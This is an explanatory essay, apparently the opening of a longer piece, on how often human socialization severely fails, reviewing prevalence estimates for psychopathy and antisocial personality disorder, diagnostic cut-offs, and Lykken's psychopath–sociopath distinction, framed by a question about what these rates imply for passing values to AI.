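# How often socialization severely fails in human populations, and what the rates imply for AI

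## What counts as a severe failure of socialization

Socialization is the process by which a person acquires the values and rules of conduct of the people who raise them and of the society around them. Parents usually begin it, and relatives, schools and other children continue it. Psychologists sometimes set a high standard for success. Under the standard in *Parental Socialization, Delinquency during Adolescence and Adjustment in Adolescents and Adult Children*, a competent adult avoids deviant behavior, keeps up close relationships, earns a living and raises children who do the same. Many decent people don't meet all of these criteria. A severe socialization failure is a narrower and worse outcome, in which an adult has a lasting disregard for other people's rights or welfare.

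Societies without Western psychiatry also recognize such people. The Yupik of northwest Alaska had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who keeps lying, cheating and stealing, ignores reprimands, and stays behind from the hunt to prey on women. One villager told the anthropologist Jane Murphy that in earlier times somebody would probably have pushed such a man off the ice, as the psychologist David Lykken recounts in *The Case for Parental Licensure* (1998). Less extreme forms of social enforcement, such as policing, punishment, reputation and exclusion, can also keep people conforming for years whatever their values, so good behavior alone is weak evidence that socialization has worked. The stricter test is internalization, which in *How we learn social norms* means following a norm from one's own motives, even when the people nearby ignore it.

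People concerned with AI ask about these failures because human upbringing seems to prove that values can pass from one mind to another without anyone writing them down. *AGI imagined*, a 2026 paper, applies theories of how children internalize their society to AI systems of human-level ability. An argument that uses upbringing as its model should also consider how often upbringing fails.

### Not knowing, not caring, not controlling

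People break the basic rules of their society for different reasons. Some never learned the rules, some know them but do not care, and some care but cannot control their behavior well enough to follow them.

Before 1984, most U.S. federal courts judged insanity defenses by some version of a Model Penal Code test, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Insanity—Prior Law* reproduces. A defendant was not responsible if a mental disease or defect left him without substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law. The code did not count an abnormality that showed itself only in repeated crime as a mental disease or defect. The test could therefore excuse failures of understanding or control, but not the indifference of someone who understood the wrong and could have held back.

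Ignorance of the rules explains little of psychopathy, the personality pattern of callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive rule-breaking. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at only .16 with unusual answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at .10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in psychopathy go along with under 3% of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and 1% of the variation in moral reasoning.

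Indifference is the better candidate, and Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser tested it directly in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups were more willing to cause a death at a distance, such as by flipping a switch, than with their own hands. The groups did not differ significantly, so the psychopathic men's moral judgment looked normal. Their emotional response did not, because the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly during a stress test in the other two groups but not in theirs. However, 14 men are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the dilemmas were hypothetical, so participants' answers had no consequences for them.

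The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, thinks "know" is too strong a word because psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a rapid word task designed to catch reactions too fast to fake. Words such as "murder" set off an automatic negative response in prisoners low in psychopathy. The response was weak or missing in those high in psychopathy, although unpleasant words with no moral content still triggered it. Whether psychopaths know moral rules matters a lot in court, but less for judging how well upbringing passes on values, since on either account they can state the rules but were never motivated by them.

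### Four definitions and four invented people

Researchers count severe failures with several definitions, and these pick out different people.

The modern concept of psychopathy goes back to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described patients who seemed normal and had superficial charm, but felt no remorse and had only shallow feelings. The standard instrument for assessing it is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files, and scores 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Some items cover emotions and dealings with others (pathological lying, manipulation, lack of empathy), and some cover lifestyle (impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off other people). A 12-item screening version, the PCL:SV, takes less time.

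Anna, a hypothetical finance director of 45, charms new colleagues, takes credit for their work, lies fluently, gets bored and moves on, and has never felt sorry about any of it. She was a well-behaved child and has no criminal record. Cleckley would have recognized her as a psychopath, since he held that not all psychopaths are criminals. The PCL-R, which Hare developed in prisons, fits her less well. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) notes that it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did, with items for juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. Suppose a rater gives her a score of 27.

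Anna cannot have antisocial personality disorder (ASPD), because that diagnosis rests mainly on a record of violating others' rights that starts early in life. Zimmerman's *Antisocial Personality Disorder (ASPD)* lists the criteria from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM. The person must be at least 18, have shown conduct disorder before 15, and show three of seven signs: repeated lawbreaking, deceit, impulsiveness, aggression, recklessness, consistent irresponsibility and lack of remorse. Only lack of remorse concerns the emotional traits central to psychopathy, and *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* uses this to distinguish the two conditions. The World Health Organization's tenth classification of diseases, ICD-10, has a counterpart called dissocial personality disorder. Its criteria include lack of empathy and, according to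 *The 'antisocial' person*, do not require the childhood history, so Anna might qualify for that diagnosis.

Martin, 26, is her opposite. At 13 he skipped school, shoplifted and started fights. Now he drives drunk, brawls, walks out of jobs and has a string of arrests. He is ashamed after each fight, and he is devoted to his small daughter. He meets more than enough criteria for ASPD without counting lack of remorse. Because his trouble is mostly with self-control, he would score points on the PCL-R for his lifestyle but few for callousness, and his total would probably fall well below the cutoff for psychopathy.

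Conduct disorder is a childhood diagnosis for repeated aggression, theft, deceit or serious rule-breaking. *DSM-5 Changes* (2016), from the US government's mental health services agency, SAMHSA, lists 15 behaviors, from bullying and fire-setting to truancy. To be diagnosed, a child must have shown three in the past 12 months, at least one of them in the past six, and the behavior must seriously impair life at home, at school or elsewhere. Leo, 14, breaks into cars with his friends, shoplifts and has run away twice. He is failing school, feels guilty about his mother, and would do anything for his friends. He meets the definition of conduct disorder now, but by 25 he may meet none of the other definitions. According to Lykken's 1995 book *The Antisocial Personalities*, the researcher Lee Robins found that about 70% of the young people with conduct disorder in her samples did not qualify for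 antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) as adults, though many had other psychiatric problems.

Callous-unemotional traits are low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling in a child. Researchers study them as a forerunner of adult psychopathy, and Marsh (2013), in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, calls early markers of this kind moderately reliable predictors of it. The DSM recognizes the traits only as an addition to conduct disorder, under the label "limited prosocial emotions". To receive the label, a child must show two of four features for at least a year and in more than one relationship: lack of guilt, lack of empathy, unconcern about performance, and shallow emotion. A 10-year-old who watches a classmate cry with mild curiosity and has never seemed sorry for anything may still have no diagnosis, because she follows the rules when she finds that easier than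 breaking them.

### Prevalence, and what a cut-off does

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of a population that has a condition. A lifetime rate counts everyone who has ever met the definition, while a 12-month rate counts those who met it in the past year. If Martin settles down at 40, he stays in the lifetime figure but drops out of the 12-month one. This matters for ASPD because its prevalence falls with age, as Zimmerman notes. Lifetime rates also depend on memory, since an interviewer may have to ask a man of 60 how often he skipped school at 12.

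Marsh reports that psychopathic traits appear to vary continuously across the population, with no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else, so any rate of psychopathy depends on where researchers set the cutoff. The usual cutoff on the PCL-R is 30. *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* reports that Scandinavian studies have used 25 because Europeans tend to score lower. Cima and colleagues used 26, and a German study, *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, used 20. Anna, who scored 27, would count as a psychopath under the Scandinavian cutoff but not under the usual one.

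The effect is even clearer with questionnaires. Many report T-scores, which set the average of a reference group at 50 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 10. Among the studies that Sanz-García and colleagues reviewed, one set the cut-off for psychopathy at 65 and others above 70. If scores follow a bell curve, about 6.7% of the reference group lies above 65 and about 2.3% above 70. These percentages follow from the shape of the curve and would be the same if the questionnaire measured shyness. Researchers can still use such a cut-off to show that one group scores higher than another, but not to estimate how many people in the reference group are dangerous.

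With those cautions, the main estimates for psychopathy and ASPD in the general adult population run from about 1% to about 5%.

### Psychopaths, sociopaths and "normal upbringing"

None of the four definitions mentions parents. Martin's parents may have been patient and competent, or they may have beaten him, and his diagnosis would be the same. Lykken proposed taking upbringing into account by distinguishing psychopaths, whose inborn temperament makes ordinary upbringing insufficient, from sociopaths, who grew up unsocialized mainly because their upbringing was deficient.

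Lykken's best-developed example of a psychopathic temperament is fearlessness. Parents rely heavily on punishment, and a child who dreads adults' displeasure learns to predict it, adopting their attitudes in the process. Children who feel little fear have much less reason to learn this. He cites work by the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska in which skillful discipline at age two predicted a working conscience at eight to ten, except in the less fearful children. Such children do respond to praise and pride, and he thought that clever, patient parents with some luck could raise one to be a hero.

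Lykken illustrates the argument with three boys. Pat is timid, bright and affectionate, and will probably turn out well even with poor parents. Mike is fearless, impulsive or aggressive, and most parents will fail to socialize him. Bill is average. Decent parents or well-behaved friends are enough to socialize him, but without either he becomes a sociopath. Since most children are like Bill, even a small minority of incompetent parents produces far more sociopaths than there are children like Mike who could become psychopaths. Lykken drew the boys' curves to show what he believed, and did not base their shape on data.

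The scheme also gives "normal upbringing" a usable meaning. Lykken accepted that ordinary middle-class parents are close to interchangeable, so most of their babies would still grow up tolerably law-abiding if the name tags in the hospital nursery were shuffled. This would not hold if the shuffle included abusive, addicted or unsocialized parents. Christopher Boyce, who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and robbed a series of banks after escaping from prison, counts as a failure despite normal upbringing because he was the son of a retired FBI agent with a large, well-socialized family. Six of the eight children of Rosa Lee, a Washington woman who taught a grandson to shoplift and brought a daughter into prostitution, are failures without a normal upbringing. The other two, like Pat, found better models outside the home and stayed out of trouble.

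Some evidence about children fits the distinction between Mikes and Bills, who should differ in how closely their behavior is tied to the parenting they received. Marsh describes research in which the quality of parenting had little to do with how badly children with callous-unemotional traits behaved, while among other children maltreatment was associated with worse behavior. Many researchers now distinguish instead between primary psychopathy, which has a core of callousness and low fear, and secondary psychopathy, which may owe more to maltreatment or disadvantage and often comes with anxiety.

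Difficult parents tend to give their children both a difficult temperament and bad parenting, so Lykken drew his two groups as overlapping and guessed that the average sociopath has a harder temperament than Bill's. He was also campaigning for a law that would license parents, and he was more confident than his evidence justified. He forecast that the number of young male sociopaths in the United States would at least double by 2011, but recorded violent crime fell over those years.

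Any claim about how well upbringing works requires this distinction, with or without the forecast. Transmission reliability is the share of people who acquire basic concern for others and respect for basic rules, given a stated kind of upbringing. A survey of ASPD or a count of prisoners groups Boyce with Rosa Lee's six, regardless of upbringing. If bad parenting raises the risk at all, such a count overstates how often adequate parenting fails.

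## Psychopathy in the general population

Most research on psychopathy takes place in prisons, where participants are easy to find and have detailed records. Far fewer studies have estimated how common psychopathy is in the general population, and their estimates range from about one adult in 200 to one in 20. Differences in method account for much of that range.

### A British household survey

In *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), the psychiatrist Jeremy Coid and his colleagues reported the first survey to apply a standardized test of psychopathy to a representative sample of a general population. They rated 638 people aged 16 to 74 from households in England, Wales and Scotland on the PCL:SV, the short version of Hare's checklist. The survey had two phases. In such surveys, interviewers ask a large sample brief screening questions, and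 trained raters then assess a smaller group at length, often picking extra people whose first answers suggested a problem. Researchers then weight the results so that those people don't count for more than their share of the population.

The weighted prevalence was 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 1.6%. The interval is wide because a rate that low in a sample of 638 represents only a handful of people.

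The figure is low even though Coid's team used a lenient cutoff of 13 out of 24 on the PCL:SV. In prisons, raters usually require 18 for psychopathy and treat 13 as the start of a milder, "subclinical" range. The survey left out prisoners, but British prisons held less than 0.2% of the country's adults. Even if a quarter of those prisoners were psychopaths, including them would have raised the national rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. A more serious worry is that psychopaths lie well. The PCL:SV does not require raters to check a person's answers against files or other people's accounts, so some psychopaths may have scored below the cutoff by lying.

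### Why the pooled estimate is higher

The meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues covered 15 studies, including Coid's survey, and 16 samples totaling 11,497 people. The pooled prevalence was 4.5%, more than seven times Coid's figure. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%, and the pooled rate varied greatly by type of study.

| Group of samples | Pooled prevalence | 95% interval |
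|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community adults | 1.9% | 0 to 5.0% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Staff of organizations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6 to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5 to 5.9% |

Some spread between samples is luck, since two small samples from the same town will rarely give the same rate. A statistic called Cochran's Q adds up how far each sample's rate lies from the pooled rate, allowing for the sample's precision. If all 16 samples shared one true rate, Q would come out near 15, one less than the number of samples. It came out at 575.22. The statistic I-squared (I²) expresses the excess as a share of the total:

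I² = (575.22 − 15) / 575.22 = 97.4%

So about 97% of the variation between samples reflects real differences in their members and methods rather than chance. Meta-analysts commonly call anything above 75% substantial.

The interval of 1.6% to 7.9% expresses uncertainty about the average of studies like these. With I² this high, a new study could easily fall outside it, as Coid's did. The average also doesn't describe any actual population, because seven of the 16 samples consisted of university students, six of adults in the community and three of people recruited through organizations.

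The choice of instrument probably explains part of the variation. Nine of the 15 studies used self-report questionnaires, while five used clinical ratings, and the two methods agree only moderately. In studies that gave both to the same people, mostly prisoners, total scores have correlated at around .3 to .4. For the core emotional and interpersonal traits, some comparisons have found that the two methods share less than 3% of their variance.

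Random measurement error also inflates the count of anything rare. For example, if 1% of people are truly above a cutoff on some trait, and random error makes up 30% of the variation in their questionnaire scores, about 2.6% will score above the cutoff. This assumes that the trait and the errors both follow bell curves. The errors move more people above the cutoff than below it because far more people are truly just below it than just above it.

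The type of sample seems to matter at least as much as the instrument. When Sanz-García and colleagues included both in one analysis, sample type remained statistically significant, while instrument narrowly missed the usual threshold. However, sixteen samples are too few to separate the two effects properly. The high figure for students is especially doubtful, since it would make them four times as likely to be psychopaths as adults in the community. Sanz-García and colleagues suggest that the subject studied may matter, and cite a study in which business students scored higher than psychology students. Youth is another possible explanation, because impulsiveness and rule-breaking are more common at 20 than at 45.

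The difference between the sexes is based on only six of the studies, one of which included no women. It matches the pattern in prisons, where Sanz-García and colleagues give the usual rates as 15 to 25% of men and 10 to 12% of women.

Members of the same team then ran their own survey, reported in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022). They gave a standard personality inventory to 682 people and applied six definitions of psychopathy drawn from the main competing theories. A trait counted as present if the person scored at least one standard deviation from the sample's average in the psychopathic direction. Most of the definitions required three-quarters of the listed traits for clinical psychopathy and 60% for subclinical psychopathy. The rates were about 0.55% for clinical and 1.65% for subclinical psychopathy,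 with no significant difference between men and women. The clinical rate is close to Coid's even though the survey used a self-report questionnaire, so self-report does not always produce high numbers. However, 0.55% of 682 is about four people, and because the definitions were relative to the sample's average, they could not detect callousness shared by a whole society.

For ordinary adults, a prevalence of roughly 1% is easier to defend than 4.5%. The community samples and the PCL-R studies come closest to measuring psychopathy in the general population, though both of their intervals extend to zero.

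### Where to draw the line

These rates all depend on classifying people as either psychopathic or not, although the traits appear to vary continuously, as Marsh reported. Taxometric analysis uses statistical methods to test whether traits cluster as they would if there were two distinct kinds of people. Guay and colleagues, cited by Sanz-García and colleagues, applied it to PCL-R scores from thousands of male prisoners and also found a continuum. Psychopathic traits also map well onto ordinary dimensions of personality, particularly low agreeableness and low conscientiousness.

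A continuous trait can still have a useful cutoff. Doctors, for example, diagnose hypertension above the blood pressure at which the risks justify treatment. In *The distribution of psychopathy among a household population*, Coid and Yang (2008) looked for a similar cutoff in the same 638 Britons by comparing PCL:SV scores with a scale of social and behavioral problems. They reported that problems rose exponentially from a score of about 11.3, and they classified the 3.6% of the sample above that score (interval 2.3% to 5.5%) as "probable" psychopaths.

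So one sample gave both 0.6% and 3.6%, with cutoffs less than two points apart on a 24-point scale. Weighting may account for some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from the change in cutoff. The case for 11.3 is also weaker than the case for a blood pressure threshold. An exponential curve steepens continuously, with no kink to mark a boundary. The PCL:SV also counts impulsive and antisocial behavior toward the score, so people with high scores were bound to have more behavioral problems.

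If the trait is continuous, a survey can only estimate how many people fall above a chosen cutoff. Others will fall just below it and be nearly as callous, so the estimate does not count a separate group of people in whom socialization failed.

### Psychopathy among the powerful

Headlines claiming that one in five chief executives is a psychopath are about people like Anna, the invented finance director. The meta-analysis found a rate of 12.9% among people in organizations, which seems to give those headlines some support. But that figure comes from three samples totaling 668 people, and its interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%.

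The highest rate, 21%, came from a 2017 book chapter by Katarina Fritzon, Nathan Brooks and two colleagues on developing a new workplace personality test. The press had already reported the figure, and according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, a trade magazine, it described 261 professionals in supply chain management. If that is the sample in the chapter, people from a single line of work make up almost two-fifths of the 668, and the 21% is not a rate for chief executives.

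In 2016 Fritzon and Brooks published a related review in *Crime Psychology Review* suggesting that as many as one in five executives showed the hallmarks of a psychopath. The journal retracted it in June 2017 after an investigation at Bond University in Australia, where Fritzon was a professor. She told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had carelessly paraphrased another student's dissertation, believing it to be Brooks's. She described a fault in the wording, not the data, and the review was separate from the chapter. The retraction is therefore a poor reason to reject the 21%, and the narrow sample is a better one.

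The same group has since reported similar results in *Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021), which studied two samples of executives, one entirely from procurement. They found more psychopathic traits than the few earlier corporate studies had, and a significant relationship between psychopathy and seniority.

A much larger body of evidence points to a small effect. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) pooled 92 independent samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak negative correlation with leadership effectiveness and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, the kind that inspires followers. Credé said in an Iowa State University release (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" of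 executive suites full of psychopaths.

A weak correlation fits badly with a rate of one executive in five, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that 1% of the public exceeds the cutoff. If leaders averaged a fifth of a standard deviation above everyone else, about 1.7% of them would exceed it. For 21% to exceed it, their average would have to be one and a half standard deviations higher, which is too large a gap for a weak correlation. A looser cutoff would require a smaller gap, but the 21% would then not be comparable to the 1%. Croom and colleagues' result on seniority still leaves open the possibility that the correlation is stronger at the very top than across leaders of every rank.

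The average also combines different results for men and women. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and to be rated well as leaders. Women with the same tendencies were rated worse, and the tendencies had almost no effect on their chances of becoming leaders. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Landay and Harms concluded that organizations are failing to screen out such men. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis that links the traits to worse performance of core tasks, less help for colleagues and more harmful conduct at work. The evidence supports a modest excess of psychopathic traits among leaders, but it falls well short of showing that psychopaths hold most positions of power.

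### Knowing the rules and caring about them

Prevalence figures don't show whether psychopaths don't know their society's moral rules or don't care about them. Cima and colleagues found evidence that they know the rules but don't care, though the study included only 14 psychopathic offenders.

Older studies tested whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a classmate is wrong even if the teacher allows it, while talking out of turn is wrong only because there is a rule against it. Most children see the difference from an early age. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders did not, and treated both kinds of act as wrong even when authorities permitted them. But prisoners who wanted to impress an interviewer had reason to condemn everything. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore gave 109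 prisoners a forced-choice version of the test, in which condemning everything would not help. IQ and some components of psychopathy predicted how well the men sorted the acts, but total psychopathy scores did not.

The weak pooled correlations that Marshall and colleagues found fit this result. The larger of the two was only .16. If scores follow bell curves, about 55% of people in the upper half for psychopathy would also be in the upper half for unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. If psychopathy involved as much ignorance of morality as popular accounts imply, the correlations would have been much larger.

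Some psychologists think that the usual dilemmas hide a deficit in the moral judgment of people with psychopathic traits. A man who would push a stranger off a bridge to save five others might care a great deal about the five. He might also attach no weight to the rule against killing, or simply prefer doing something to doing nothing, and a single answer doesn't show which. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, separated these motives by varying whether a moral norm forbids or requires acting, and whether acting does more good than harm or more harm than good. The pattern of answers gives separate estimates of a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and general preference for inaction. People with more psychopathic traits differed substantially from the others, most of all in giving less weight to norms. This contradicts a 2020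 review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths, which found no consistent, well-replicated evidence of a deficit in moral judgment.

The two sides partly measure different things. The prisoners in Aharoni's study had to recognize which acts people regard as morally wrong. In the newer dilemmas, participants judge what someone should do, and a person can recognize a norm but give it little weight in that judgment. Questionnaires about moral priorities fit this reading, since people with more psychopathic traits tend to rate preventing harm and being fair as less important. The best-supported account is therefore that most psychopaths have learned their society's rules but lack much of the usual concern for the people those rules protect. Subtler deficits in judgment remain possible, especially in people with the most pronounced emotional traits.

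How far that lack of concern comes from genes and how far from upbringing is a question for twin and adoption studies.

### How much harm psychopathy predicts

Indifference to others need not lead to violence, and Larsen and his colleagues have also questioned whether psychopaths are as dangerous as their reputation suggests. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo addressed this dispute in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They identified 33 reviews and combined 17 results from ten of them, covering about 77,000 people. "Dangerousness" included new offenses after an earlier sentence, violence inside institutions, self-reported aggression and aggression in laboratory tasks.

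The pooled correlation between psychopathy scores and dangerousness was .284, with an interval from .233 to .336. The scores are thus associated with about 8% of the variation in dangerousness. This correlation is fairly strong for a single trait. Most personal characteristics correlate with violence and reoffending at below .20, a criminal record at .20 to .30, and purpose-built risk assessment tools at .30 to .40. The evidence was strongest for general reoffending, violent reoffending and bullying among young people, and weaker for sexual reoffending and violence between partners.

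The correlation was .335 in studies that measured psychopathy by questionnaire and .210 in studies that used clinical ratings. Questionnaires can inflate the correlation when the same person reports both their personality and their aggression. Clinical ratings can inflate it too, because raters often take both the psychopathy score and the record of misconduct from one case file, and the PCL-R gives points for past offending. The reviewers judged 21 of the 33 reviews to be low quality, although excluding low-quality results barely changed their own pooled figure.

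The correlation also doesn't show that psychopathy causes the harm. Gillespie and colleagues cite one study that followed young people over time and found that psychopathic tendencies were more likely to develop in response to changes in antisocial behavior than the reverse. Other studies they cite found that children with such tendencies later showed more severe and persistent antisocial behavior, even after controlling for their initial behavior.

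With a correlation of this size, many psychopaths may be harmless, and many dangerous people may not be psychopaths. If both traits followed bell curves, someone whose psychopathy score only just reached the top 1% would have about a 15% chance of being among the most dangerous 5% of the population, three times the average risk. More than nine in ten of the most dangerous 5% would have psychopathy scores below the top 1%.

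## Antisocial personality disorder in the United States

Surveys of antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) can be much larger than surveys of psychopathy, because an interviewer can ask about fights and arrests without judging whether someone is callous. The main recent American survey is the third National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC-III), with face-to-face interviews of 36,309 adults in 2012 and 2013. *The Epidemiology of Antisocial Behavioral Syndromes in Adulthood* (2017) reports that 4.3% of American adults had met the criteria for ASPD at some time in their lives. Another 20.3% had shown the adult part of the disorder without the childhood part.

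### From criteria to a count

Besides conduct disorder before 15, the diagnosis requires at least three of seven signs since that age. The DSM-5, the manual's current edition, spells them out:

- repeatedly doing things that are grounds for arrest
- deceitfulness, such as habitual lying or conning people
- impulsiveness, or failure to plan ahead
- irritability and aggressiveness, with repeated fights or assaults
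- reckless disregard for their own or other people's safety
- consistent irresponsibility, such as repeatedly failing to hold a job or pay debts
- lack of remorse, meaning indifference to having hurt, mistreated or stolen from someone, or making excuses for it

The behavior must not occur only during schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Any three adult signs are enough, so 99 combinations qualify, and 42 of them do not include lack of remorse. Two people can both qualify without sharing any adult signs.

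The first NESARC surveyed 43,093 adults in 2001 and 2002. According to *Prevalence, Correlates, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Antisocial Personality Syndromes* (Compton, Conway and colleagues, 2005), experienced Census Bureau interviewers, who were not clinicians, read fixed questions from a computer. Respondents received the diagnosis if they reported enough symptoms of conduct disorder before age 15, at least one of which had caused them problems, and enough adult signs since then. NESARC-III used an updated version of the same interview. Because the adult count starts at 15, someone who fought, drove recklessly and walked out of jobs at 17 can meet the adult criteria even after decades of good behavior since then.

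The first survey put the lifetime rate of ASPD at 3.6%, with rates of 5.5% in men and 1.9% in women. To check the diagnosis, interviewers repeated the questions with 282 people about ten weeks later. Agreement between the two interviews, measured by kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers regard that as good for a personality disorder. But at a prevalence of 3.6%, it implies that about a third of the people who qualified at one interview would not qualify at the other, even though a lifetime diagnosis cannot disappear in ten weeks. The check is also imprecise because only about ten of the 282 people would have ASPD.

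A lifetime rate should not fall as people get older, but in the first survey the odds of ASPD were almost 15 times as high for adults under 30 as for those aged 65 and over. Early deaths and differences between generations may explain some of this, but older people have probably also forgotten much of what they did. The criteria may also suit younger people better. *Age bias in the criteria for antisocial personality disorder* found evidence of age bias in three criteria, using data from NESARC-III.

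### One adult in four

Together, the two groups in NESARC-III make up about a quarter of American adults, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ASPD marks a rare and distinct failure.

The diagnosis is rare mainly because of the childhood requirement, which excludes more than four in five of the people with the adult pattern. Whether someone meets that requirement depends on what they remember or admit about their early teens. In the first survey, 3.6% of adults had both conduct disorder and the adult pattern, while 1.1% had conduct disorder alone, so more than three-quarters of the people who recalled conduct disorder had gone on to ASPD. In Lee Robins's samples of young people with conduct disorder, about 30% did. A likely reason is that adults who settled down are more apt to forget or play down what they did at 12 than those who stayed in trouble.

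The diagnosis doesn't look very distinct from the adult pattern alone, either. *Three-Year Follow-Up of Syndromal Antisocial Behavior in Adults* (Goldstein and Grant, 2009) compared people from the first survey who had ASPD with people who had only the adult pattern. Those with ASPD reported an average of 9.7 antisocial symptoms since age 15, against 6.6 in the other group, and more than twice as many violent ones. Goldstein and Grant judged this a fairly modest difference of degree rather than kind. They proposed that the manual either drop the childhood requirement or add a separate diagnosis for people with only the adult pattern.

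Dropping the requirement would raise the NESARC-III rate of ASPD to about 25%. It is very unlikely that a quarter of Americans have a lasting disregard for other people, so the adult criteria, as the survey applies them, must include a lot of less serious misconduct. The rise between surveys in the share of adults with only the adult pattern, from 12.3% to 20.3% in about 11 years, suggests the same. Most of the people eligible for the second survey were already adults during the first, so their lifetime histories can't have changed that much. DSM-5 left the criteria for ASPD essentially unchanged, so revisions to the interview more plausibly explain the rise.

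### Who goes on violating others' rights

A lifetime diagnosis also doesn't show whether the behavior has continued. In 2004 and 2005, interviewers asked 34,653 people from the first survey what they had done in the roughly three years since. The group included 1,154 people with ASPD and 4,196 with only the adult pattern. Goldstein and Grant separately counted "major violations" of others' rights, which included theft, forgery, fire-setting, forced sex, repeatedly starting fights, using a weapon and deliberately hurting a person or an animal.

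| Reported over three years | ASPD | Adult pattern only |
|---|---|---|
| No antisocial behavior | 52.2% | 62.5% |
| No major violation | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| No violence | 86.5% | 93.9% |

About one in five people with ASPD therefore admitted a major violation. Women with the diagnosis were about as likely as men to do so. After Goldstein and Grant adjusted for people's circumstances, other disorders and earlier antisocial behavior, having ASPD rather than only the adult pattern of antisocial behavior no longer predicted who would continue that behavior.

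Combining these shares with the rates in the first survey gives a rough estimate that 0.8% of adults had ASPD and reported a major violation during the three years, while about 1.5% had only the adult pattern and reported one. Among these people, those with only the adult pattern, who do not qualify for the diagnosis, outnumbered those with ASPD by about two to one.

The true figures are probably higher, because people may hide serious offenses and because the follow-up left out anyone who had since gone to prison. Three years is also a short time, and some respondents may have stopped long before the first interview. Studies of people already identified by doctors found less improvement. Donald Black and colleagues followed 71 men with ASPD for 16 to 45 years after they left a psychiatric hospital. By the end, 27% no longer showed the disorder and another 31% had improved, typically from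 around the age of 40. A survey diagnosis covers many milder cases, so it predicts a person's future less well than a hospital diagnosis.

In the follow-up group, 61.4% of people with ASPD reported a family history of antisocial behavior, compared with 47.9% of those with only the adult pattern. Such a history could reflect a harmful upbringing, shared genes or both, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

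### Why another survey found 1%

*Antisocial Personality Disorder*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives a 12-month rate of 1.0%, based on the 2001–2003 National Comorbidity Survey Replication.

The time period explains much of the gap with NESARC-III. In the NESARC follow-up, 31.7% of people with ASPD reported two or more antisocial behaviors over three years. If the same share applied to the 4.3% in NESARC-III, about 1.4% of adults would have had both a lifetime diagnosis and a recent pattern of misconduct. Two behaviors are too few for a current diagnosis, so one would expect a 12-month rate near 1%.

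The two surveys also used different interviews. The 1.0% comes from 214 people whom an experienced clinical interviewer assessed by telephone, with an interview known for conservative results. One percent of 214 is about two people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. When the researchers used screening questions to extend the results to 5,692 people, the estimate fell to 0.6%, which they considered more accurate. But the same interview found ASPD in 4.1% of a community sample in Baltimore, so the rate also depends heavily on the population studied.

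Estimates in the wider literature vary just as widely. *Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* cites a range from 1% to 6.8% for men and from 0.2% to 1% for women. The first NESARC's rate for women, 1.9%, is above the range for women.

### Prisoners

Household surveys miss people in prison, where ASPD is far more common. A 2002 review by Seena Fazel and John Danesh, long the standard source, found it in 47% of male prisoners and 21% of female prisoners. *Mental and physical health morbidity among people in prisons* (Favril, Rich and colleagues, 2024) gives newer estimates of 45.8% for men, 27.2% for women and 40.4% overall. These come from a reanalysis of an older review covering 13,844 prisoners in high-income countries, so they are of little use for judging how prison populations have changed since.

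Results vary widely among the surveys behind the average. Favril and colleagues calculated that a new survey's result would probably fall between 0.8% and 80% (the 95% prediction interval). ASPD is clearly common in prisons, but the average is a poor predictor of the rate in any one prison. The diagnosis is much broader than psychopathy, which applies to perhaps 15% to 25% of male prisoners.

Leaving out prisoners hardly changes the national rate. Around the time of NESARC-III, American prisons and jails held about 0.9% of adults. If 40% of these prisoners had ASPD, including them would raise the lifetime rate from 4.3% to about 4.6%.

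### Conduct, circumstances and values

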